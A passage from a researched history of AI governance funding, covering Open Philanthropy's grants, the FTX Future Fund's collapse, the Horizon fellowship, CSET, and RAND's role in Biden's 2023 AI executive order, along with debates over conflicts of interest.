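In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published in April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that "much has changed" since his earlier post and listed measures that he thought would probably reduce the risk. He would require a licence to develop frontier models or to assemble large clusters of advanced chips. Developers would have to meet strict security rules, submit to some independent testing and report certain incidents to a regulator. He also wanted a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly, perhaps with a power switch that hackers could not reach through a network.

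He presented the list as his own opinion, not Open Philanthropy's, and warned that any of the policies might do harm. None was detailed enough to enact, though experts had begun drafting most of them. He invited people with skills, contacts or money to help develop the ideas or advocate for them.

Other groups in this history would have disagreed with parts of it. Muehlhauser guessed that a national research cloud, a public supply of computing power for researchers, would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI development and let more people train dangerous models. GovAI's Policy Team had planned to help design the American version, and CLTR had asked for something similar in Britain.

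Open Philanthropy continued to leave most advocacy to the groups it funded. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in November 2024 that its AI teams spent "almost no time" arguing for specific policies themselves (lukeprog, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). Its grantees did advocate for policies, sometimes opposing ones. Most of the money still went to training people and to basic research. By 2025 the organisation was more open about its policy preferences. Berger and Oehlsen's examples of policy work they found valuable included California's bill SB 53, which would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices.

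### Other donors before FTX

Jaan Tallinn was the most important of the other donors. He gave to GovAI, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund made the $1 million grant that supported CLTR in its first known year.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, mostly made small grants, many to individuals. It distributed $2.08 million to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). From January 2022 to April 2023 it made 327 grants averaging about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*), more than twice as much money per month as in the second half of 2021. A few of its AI grants paid for policy research. This included surveys of experts and the public by Noemi Dreksler at GovAI, according to the ARM Fund, which the same grantmaking team launched in December 2023.

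### What the FTX Future Fund promised

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism after Moskovitz and Tuna. His Future Fund opened to the public in late February 2022. Four months later it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead et al., *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, more than for any other subject, but they totalled only $20 million.

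The fund took a different approach to the difficulty Muehlhauser had in finding projects. It gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them choose which projects to fund. Its staff checked each choice for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours.

The larger AI grants that Beckstead and colleagues described were for technical work, such as $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant from language models. Two smaller grants were closer to policy. The Federation of American Scientists was to get $1 million for two staff to work for three years on AI policy and skilled immigration. AI Impacts was to get up to $250,000 to repeat the survey of machine-learning researchers that Grace and Dafoe had reported in 2017.

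The fund had set aside over $100 million for its regrantors to use by the autumn. By mid-June they had used about $31 million, and about $25 million more in grants was close to approval.

### After the bankruptcy

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 because it could not return its customers' deposits, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid could expect never to receive it. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It ended the grant that December and promised to return the money (ProPublica, 2022).

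Groups that had already been paid could be asked to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate try to recover payments from the two years before the filing, if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Gifts meet that second condition, and the Future Fund was less than a year old, so all its grants were recent enough to attract a claim. A charity that had acted honestly and spent the money on salaries could still face a demand for it. In 2023 FTX's advisers sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had taught law at Stanford, and cited $5.5 million in gifts to the university, Fortune (2023) reported.

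ARC was in an unusually good position because it had not spent most of the $1.25 million it received from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. It announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the full sum aside until it knew how to return it. In a 2024 update, ARC confirmed that it had paid the estate after deducting its legal and administrative costs, so the amount returned was a little less than the $1.25 million usually quoted.

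ARC also had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of $1.25 million over two years. Its stated purpose was general support, following an earlier grant in March, though the matching sum suggests that it replaced the FTX money. ARC said the moral question was harder for groups that had spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

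GovAI was exposed to FTX's collapse through the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that was then its fiscal sponsor. The Future Fund had listed a grant of nearly $14 million to the charity for conferences, student groups and other work unrelated to GovAI. Any claim by the FTX estate to recover the grant would have been against the charity, which held GovAI's accounts. The charity later reached a settlement with the estate.

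The direct loss to AI policy was probably modest, because FTX had given it little by the summer of 2022. The people most affected were probably students and independent researchers living on small grants, most of whom left no public account of what they did next. For the organisations, losing an alternative to Open Philanthropy mattered more than losing the money. A group that Muehlhauser turned down in mid-2022 could still ask any of 100 regrantors for funding, but that option was gone by December.

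Open Philanthropy's own giving to the field rose soon afterwards. In April and May 2023 it recommended larger grants to Epoch and GovAI than their previous ones, and $5.5 million for AI research at RAND. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy (2024) connected its expanded work on catastrophic risks with a couple of chaotic years outside the organisation. The collapse of FTX was only part of that chaos, and ChatGPT would have been a reason to spend more on AI policy even if FTX had survived.

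### How much came from one funder

The table adds up grants announced from 2021 to 2023 for which both the donor and the amount are known.

| Function | Recipients | Total | Share from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security think tanks | CSET, RAND | $47.5 million | 100% |
| Data and forecasting | Epoch, AI Impacts | $9.1 million | 97% |
| Policy research | GovAI, CLTR, Federation of American Scientists | $7.6 million | 73% |
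| Fellowships in government | Horizon | $3 million | 100% |
| Model evaluation | ARC | $2.8 million | 55% |
| All of these | | $69.9 million | 95% |

One $42 million grant to CSET makes up 60% of the total, and CSET also studied subjects with little connection to catastrophic risk. Without that grant, Open Philanthropy's share is 87%. ARC's row includes the FTX grant that ARC returned, and it covers funding for ARC's theory work as well as its evaluations. Without the FTX grant, all the money in that row came from Open Philanthropy.

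These percentages are probably too high, because Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to find than anyone else's. The table omits at least $1.8 million that CLTR had raised by mid-2022, as well as gifts to GovAI from Tallinn and others. Some donors and recipients prefer privacy. Bergal and colleagues left out public reports on 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees who requested this, and who received $1.41 million in total. The table also excludes groups that mainly did technical research, such as the Center for AI Safety, and what AI companies spent on their own policy staff.

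Dependence on one funder mattered most when that funder had limits on what it would support. Open Philanthropy mainly advised Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which made the final decision. Muehlhauser confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work but that promising projects were scarce. Oliver Habryka, who had helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted this. He thought founders would be less likely to start such projects if they knew the main funder would not support them (lukeprog).

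Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced across all subjects. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI governance, where Habryka admitted he knew less. Neither published figures that would settle the matter.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's donors and staff had close links to two of the companies that its grantees wanted governments to regulate. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) described many of these links.

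In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million the next year, and Asana and OpenAI later shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and the husband of Anthropic's president, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran the AI governance grants. He disclosed this in a footnote to his 12 ideas, adding that he had no shares and took no pay.

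Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had also invested in Anthropic, so the field's three largest sources of private money all had a stake in the same company. Tallinn has defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, and that his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments would do best.

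Critics said that the funder and the companies would both benefit. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows in Congress working on subjects in which their funder had an interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive. He described the OpenAI grant as support for safety work, not an investment, and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

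Levine's argument holds for a start-up content to build smaller models. As Raji argued, one that wants to compete with OpenAI would need the same licence but have far less money for lawyers and tests. But the companies did not all want licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Two months earlier, Muehlhauser, an Anthropic director, had included licensing on his list. If he was trying to serve the company's interests, its leaders disagreed with him about what those interests were.

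The ties could also have had subtler effects, for instance on which groups felt free to criticise Anthropic. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that frontier AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. Habryka worried about whether groups could criticise the funder itself. He guessed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz, and that criticising Open Philanthropy was much less risky (lukeprog).

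### The Anthropic shares and a new name

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Levine would not name the nonprofit. The stake was worth billions of dollars by 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading and the New York Times reported the transfer. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) quotes the Times article at length.

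The transfer answers the charge that the couple were using grants to enrich themselves. Some conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and outsiders cannot check whom it funds. Moskovitz, who had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that all the leading companies should slow down.

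Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after starting several funds that pooled money from multiple donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* It now wanted to advise many wealthy people, rather than mainly one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. But the couple had supplied most of the $7 billion it had directed by September 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

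Much of the new money may come from Anthropic. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Semafor expected Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes made at AI companies. Transformer found that the groups likely to benefit remembered FTX, the last company whose success promised to transform their budgets. Some of these groups also have to decide whether they can take the money. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its rule is harder to apply when an employee gives to a fund whose advisers choose METR.

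## Fellowships and think tanks bring the work to Washington, 2019–2023

Open Philanthropy spent much of its AI policy money in Washington. It paid to start a think tank there in 2019 and a fellowship programme in 2022. People from both soon held jobs in Congress, federal agencies and the White House.

### CSET and the Biden White House

When Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, it thought American security officials often confused having the best technology with being safe. A country can lead the world in AI and still suffer a serious accident, or enter an arms race in which each side has a reason to strike first. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* credits this view to *Technology Roulette*, a report by former navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

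Open Philanthropy gave CNAS several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. One grant, in 2020, was for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from many sources.

Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might do harm by drawing officials' attention to AI and prompting regulation too early, but it trusted CSET to be careful. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, explained similar doubts in more detail the following year.

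One of CSET's main goals was to prepare its staff for "key roles within the policy community". Open Philanthropy described eight members of the founding team, five of whom had already worked in intelligence, defence or national security. Helen Toner was the clearest link to the older AI governance groups. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, then studied China's AI industry in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

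Matheny left CSET in March 2021 for the White House, where he held three technology and national security posts at once. CSET reported that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but it gave more. In August 2021, CSET announced that its main funder had added $42 million, bringing its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy's grant pages list slightly different sums, with $8 million recommended in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and some former employees worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

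### How an outside employer lends staff to the government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university or an eligible nonprofit, normally for up to two years. The agency and the employer sign an agreement on what the person will do and how much of the salary, if any, the agency will pay. The person can return to the old job afterwards. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, counts the Act among three promising ways to bring in AI experts quickly during a national security crisis, but finds significant limits in all three.

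Ben Buchanan, for example, was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity when Matheny recruited him to the White House under the Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on government records, that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

Buchanan stayed for all four years of Biden's term and became special adviser on AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes him as part of a small White House team that acted early to restrict chip exports.

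The Washington Examiner presented this as a possible conflict of interest. CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

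The reimbursements weaken the charge because they mean that taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's White House job. Anthropic's letter also came more than two years after the first controls. It is evidence that the company supported the policy, but not that it helped make it.

Critics had a better argument about secrecy. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies who was working for them under the Act. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Cruz argued in his letter to the National Science Foundation that they could therefore get staff "at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He was wrong about the cost in Buchanan's case. Cruz also noted that the foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions, so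 the practice was not limited to AI. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, a British group in contact with American lawmakers, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot had a short contract at OpenAI before he joined the team that launched CSET, where he helped recruit staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them first.

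Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship programme. Zwetsloot had no charity of his own, so he ran it independently while Open Philanthropy paid for it. The Technology Policy Fellowship invited applications by September 2021 for placements in 2022. The first cohort cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940, including grants to the fellows and to some of their host organisations. Zwetsloot's new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme.

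Applicants needed the right to work in the United States but no policy experience. They sent essays and a CV, and think tank applicants also sent a writing sample. Those chosen for think tanks and executive agencies trained for eight weeks, spending about seven hours a week online and one weekend in Washington. They then had two months to get an offer from a host, and the programme's staff helped with introductions and interview practice. Anyone without an offer by then had to leave, but all 15 finalists found a place. Fellows bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, then had three more weeks to find an office to host them.

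Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, went to think tanks for six months. Other fellows had one-year placements, and everyone could seek a second term. For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy offered $70,000 a year to junior fellows and $105,000 to the others, plus $15,000 for health care. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

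Ten of the first fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Of these fifteen, ten went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to the Senate. Max Katz, a physicist from the chip company Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Lisa Einstein went from Stanford to the federal cybersecurity agency. Di Cooke, who had been a GovAI fellow and had worked at CSER, went to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

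Besides Cooke's, only two of the biographies that Open Philanthropy published mention work for groups in or close to effective altruism. Jassi Pannu had held a position at FHI, and Hadrien Pouget had done research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The programme mostly recruited new people and moved few existing researchers from Oxford or the Bay Area.

### Politico's investigation

On 13 October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows had also worked for the House Science Committee, the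 Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the programme a conflict of interest. He did not want fellows to draft laws or brief legislators on matters where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had listed both tasks among the duties of fellows in Congress.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Speaking for Open Philanthropy, Mike Levine said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon was independent. Both men pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also funded fellows in Congress.

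The congressional offices gave Politico different answers:

- Heinrich's office said that he made the decisions and that his fellow always worked under senior staff.
- Young's office said that its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was concentrating on biotechnology.
- Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.
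- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.
- Rounds's office did not respond.

Supervision limits what a fellow can do, though senior staff who know little about AI may struggle to judge a fellow's draft. The limits on charities' lobbying are also hard to apply to the arrangement, because a fellow who drafts a bill on a senator's instructions is probably not lobbying for Horizon.

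Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. At least in its early rounds, the programme seems to have favoured people interested in the subject without requiring them to agree about it.

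David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon could hide where the money came from. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give an updated total. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on later tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through two charities that pass on money from other donors, so the couple's share could be higher.

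### The objection that present harms would lose out

Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, had a different complaint. Raji told Politico that the network's concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wanted to know how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what the predictions were based on. He expected Congress to pay attention to AI only briefly, and if it had just one chance to legislate, a focus on extinction would leave less time for discrimination.

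Levine answered that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its concern about catastrophic risk. A spokesman for RAND, where Matheny was now chief executive, said that analysts could discuss both kinds of harm at once. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts set the agenda, which included how to audit AI tools for equity.

The first cohort offers some evidence for his view. Michael Yang spent his fellowship on equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. In September 2023, that group and others held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, partly to counter Open Philanthropy's influence.

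Present harms stayed on the agenda. Biden's executive order on AI, issued 17 days after the article, covered civil rights and consumer protection as well as dangerous models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI. Nobody can say whether Congress would have done more about discrimination if its new AI staff had specialised in it. Raji's point about resources is stronger, since her side had no network with comparable money.

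### How far the work moved

The available staff figures cover different kinds of job, but they give a rough idea of where each organisation grew.

| Organisation | 2020–2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, about 40 staff at its peak, including GovAI | Oxford, unable to hire | Closed |
| GovAI | Oxford, 9 researchers in 2020 | Oxford, about 20 staff | London, 40 staff at the start of the year, with a Washington office planned |
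| CSET | Washington, more than 50 staff by August 2021 | Washington | Washington |
| Horizon | Not yet founded | Washington, more than a dozen AI fellows in placements | Washington, 35 new fellows |
| METR | Not yet founded | Berkeley, part of ARC until December | Berkeley, about 35 staff |

Washington gained think tank researchers and people inside government, but GovAI moved from Oxford to London, where CLTR remained. Most model evaluation took place in Berkeley and London, where METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had their staff. Open Philanthropy kept its main office in San Francisco.

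The older groups mostly stayed where they were, while a separate workforce formed in Washington. Toner, Zwetsloot and Cooke did move there, but many of their new colleagues came from the security agencies, industry or American universities.

### Horizon after 2023

Horizon kept its standing in Washington after the change of government. Cause IQ, which compiles data from nonprofits' tax filings, lists Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, as a board member. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

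That article also revived the argument about influence. Two fellows had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. Someone close to Horizon said fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

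By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows placed that year, all of them in Congress. Horizon said a shortage of its own staff was the main obstacle to further growth.

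Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base pay for 2027 as $78,000 for junior fellows and $130,000 for fellows. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience or more, pays at least $190,000. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in the executive branch as soon as possible. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, though applicants usually want such jobs already.

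In 2025 Horizon added the Career Accelerator, a nine-month, part-time online programme for people who want to enter AI policy but do not need a placement. It offers training, a mentor and introductions to employers. Each participant can request up to $100,000 for costs such as an unpaid policy job or a move to Washington, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The first two groups had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants. Horizon planned to expand to at least 100 participants and $1 million in grants a year. In 2023 Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped the government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

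## RAND turns to AI, 2022–2023

After helping to create CSET and the Horizon fellowship, Open Philanthropy paid RAND to start working on AI. RAND has done research for the US government since the 1940s, first on defence and later on many other areas of policy, and it manages four federally funded research centres. In 2022 and 2023 it hired former White House officials, opened a centre for technology and security policy, and helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI.

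### Matheny, Alstott and the new centre

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, left the White House to become president of RAND on 5 July 2022. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011, according to RAND (2022). Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, also moved to RAND. He had held technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, and before that had managed research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting for the intelligence agencies.

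Alstott became the founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). He also ran a technology forecasting programme at the US National Science Foundation, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025).

TASP resembled a fellowship programme in some ways. It hired some researchers for fixed terms, and RAND told applicants in a job advertisement, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, that former staff had gone on to the National Security Council and the Department of Commerce. RAND also hosted Horizon fellows and started its own training programme in technology policy.

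Some staff came from the older AI governance groups. Lennart Heim had led GovAI's work on computing power. By mid-2024, when CPDP's *Lennart Heim* listed him as a conference speaker, he was at TASP in Washington. He led the centre's research on compute and taught at RAND's graduate school, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*. He was still working on much the same subject, but for an organisation that federal officials had known for decades.

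### How much Open Philanthropy gave

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it to start the training programme and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that Open Philanthropy had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the gift.

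He recommended another $10.5 million that October, on the same terms. Matheny divided it between the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

The press and politicians gave different totals because they counted different gifts:

- Politico reported in October 2023 that RAND had received the $5.5 million and another $10 million, in May, for work on biosecurity. These make $15.5 million, which is why *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* refers to "more than $15 million".
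- Senator Ted Cruz wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a year for work on AI. He was adding the April and October gifts and leaving out the biosecurity money.

The May and October gifts had different purposes. The three gifts made in 2023 total $26 million.

Most of RAND's clients choose the subject of the work they commission. A discretionary gift lets RAND study questions that no government department has asked about, and the donor cannot reject a report it dislikes. But Open Philanthropy had paid for almost everything Matheny did at CSET and knew his interests well, so it could expect him to spend the money on subjects it cared about without being told to.

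### The proposal that was "not a RAND report"

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He wanted Congress to require licences in order to "constrain the proliferation" of these systems. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document, and his name, off the public internet.

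Politico published parts of the email that October. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed its contents and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private "because it was not yet final".

For tax purposes, sending the plan to congressional staff was probably direct lobbying, unless it qualified as nonpartisan research. Alstott approached both parties, which supports that exception, but outsiders could not check whether the private document set out the facts fairly. If Alstott was acting as a private citizen, his time would not count towards RAND's lobbying. Hiday's answer makes this less likely, because he spoke for RAND about the document and called it unfinished rather than personal.

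The legal question matters little in practice, because a few days of one researcher's time would have cost RAND a very small share of its budget.

Alstott may have been borrowing RAND's reputation. RAND asks people to trust its research because other experts review it, anyone can read it and each publication names its funders. The licensing plan had none of these safeguards, yet congressional staff presumably knew where its author worked. The label "not a RAND report" was accurate, and readers could tell from it that the usual checks did not apply, but it also allowed Alstott to promote a policy that RAND had not reviewed.

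Alstott's work was advocacy as well as policy development, because he had chosen one option, written it up in detail and taken it to people who could help to pass it. Some of the secrecy has an innocent explanation. Researchers often circulate drafts privately to find mistakes, and a half-finished bill can cause confusion if it spreads. RAND's leaders were also open about their opinion, as Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

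### Alstott's testimony to the Senate

On 19 September 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on threats from advanced technology, Alstott publicly recommended that the government oversee the chips used for AI, the training of powerful models and their release (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He said the opinions were his own and not RAND's.

In his written testimony, Alstott said existing AI models could help terrorists and other non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, asked about this risk, he said researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND was then running an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with AI and some without. In January 2024, it reported no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The experiment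 tested 2023 models, and Alstott had been more worried about later ones, but his written claim was stronger than the evidence RAND had when he made it.

Another witness, CSET's director Dewey Murdick, was less concerned about chatbots. He told the senators that information about dangerous pathogens was already very easy to find, and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority.

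The hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), also shows why legislators and officials might want outside help with drafting. Senator Mitt Romney said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations and that it was unreasonable to expect senators to write a bill on the subject themselves. The third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described a severe shortage of AI experts in the executive branch.

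### Three accounts of RAND's part in the executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Section 4 covers safety and security, including reports from developers of powerful models.

In December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to shape it. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about the story in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon was more concerned that the people involved had ties to effective altruism and, through it, to leading AI companies than about a think tank advising the White House or officials moving between the two, which he did not think unusual.

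According to Cruz, days before Biden signed the executive order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it. A spokesman later described RAND's contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that Hiday said RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

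Cruz made the strongest claim, writing in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. He also argued that the order was part of a plan to censor Americans. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), the first of Cruz's five requests was for a detailed explanation of RAND's role. He gave Matheny two weeks to reply.

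In all three accounts, RAND contributed before Biden signed the order. They differ mainly on how much it contributed, and that difference may be smaller than it looks, because making a recommendation to someone writing an order can mean suggesting text for it. None of the accounts shows how much of RAND's wording reached the final version.

The legal definition of lobbying is a poor guide to influence in this case. Under US tax law, helping with an executive order is not lobbying, because an order is not legislation. The separate law on lobbying disclosure covers executive orders, but it exempts written information that an official has asked for. RAND could therefore have drafted all of section 4 without using any of its lobbying allowance, while Alstott's email about a licensing bill that never passed might have counted towards it.

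### Did the order contain all six recommendations?

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The table compares the testimony with section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check the identity of customers doing very large computations | Requires owners to report clusters. Tells the Commerce Department to propose rules on identifying foreign customers, but not American ones. Sets no security standard for clusters | Partly included |
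| Developers of powerful models must protect them from theft and leaks | Requires developers to report their security measures, but not to have any particular ones | Weaker version |
| Independent assessors must check frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Requires developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Gives nobody the power to stop a model | Mostly missing |
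| Companies and government should have a legal "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | No such protection | Missing |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must check who their customers are | Creates a framework that encourages DNA suppliers to screen customers | Weaker version |
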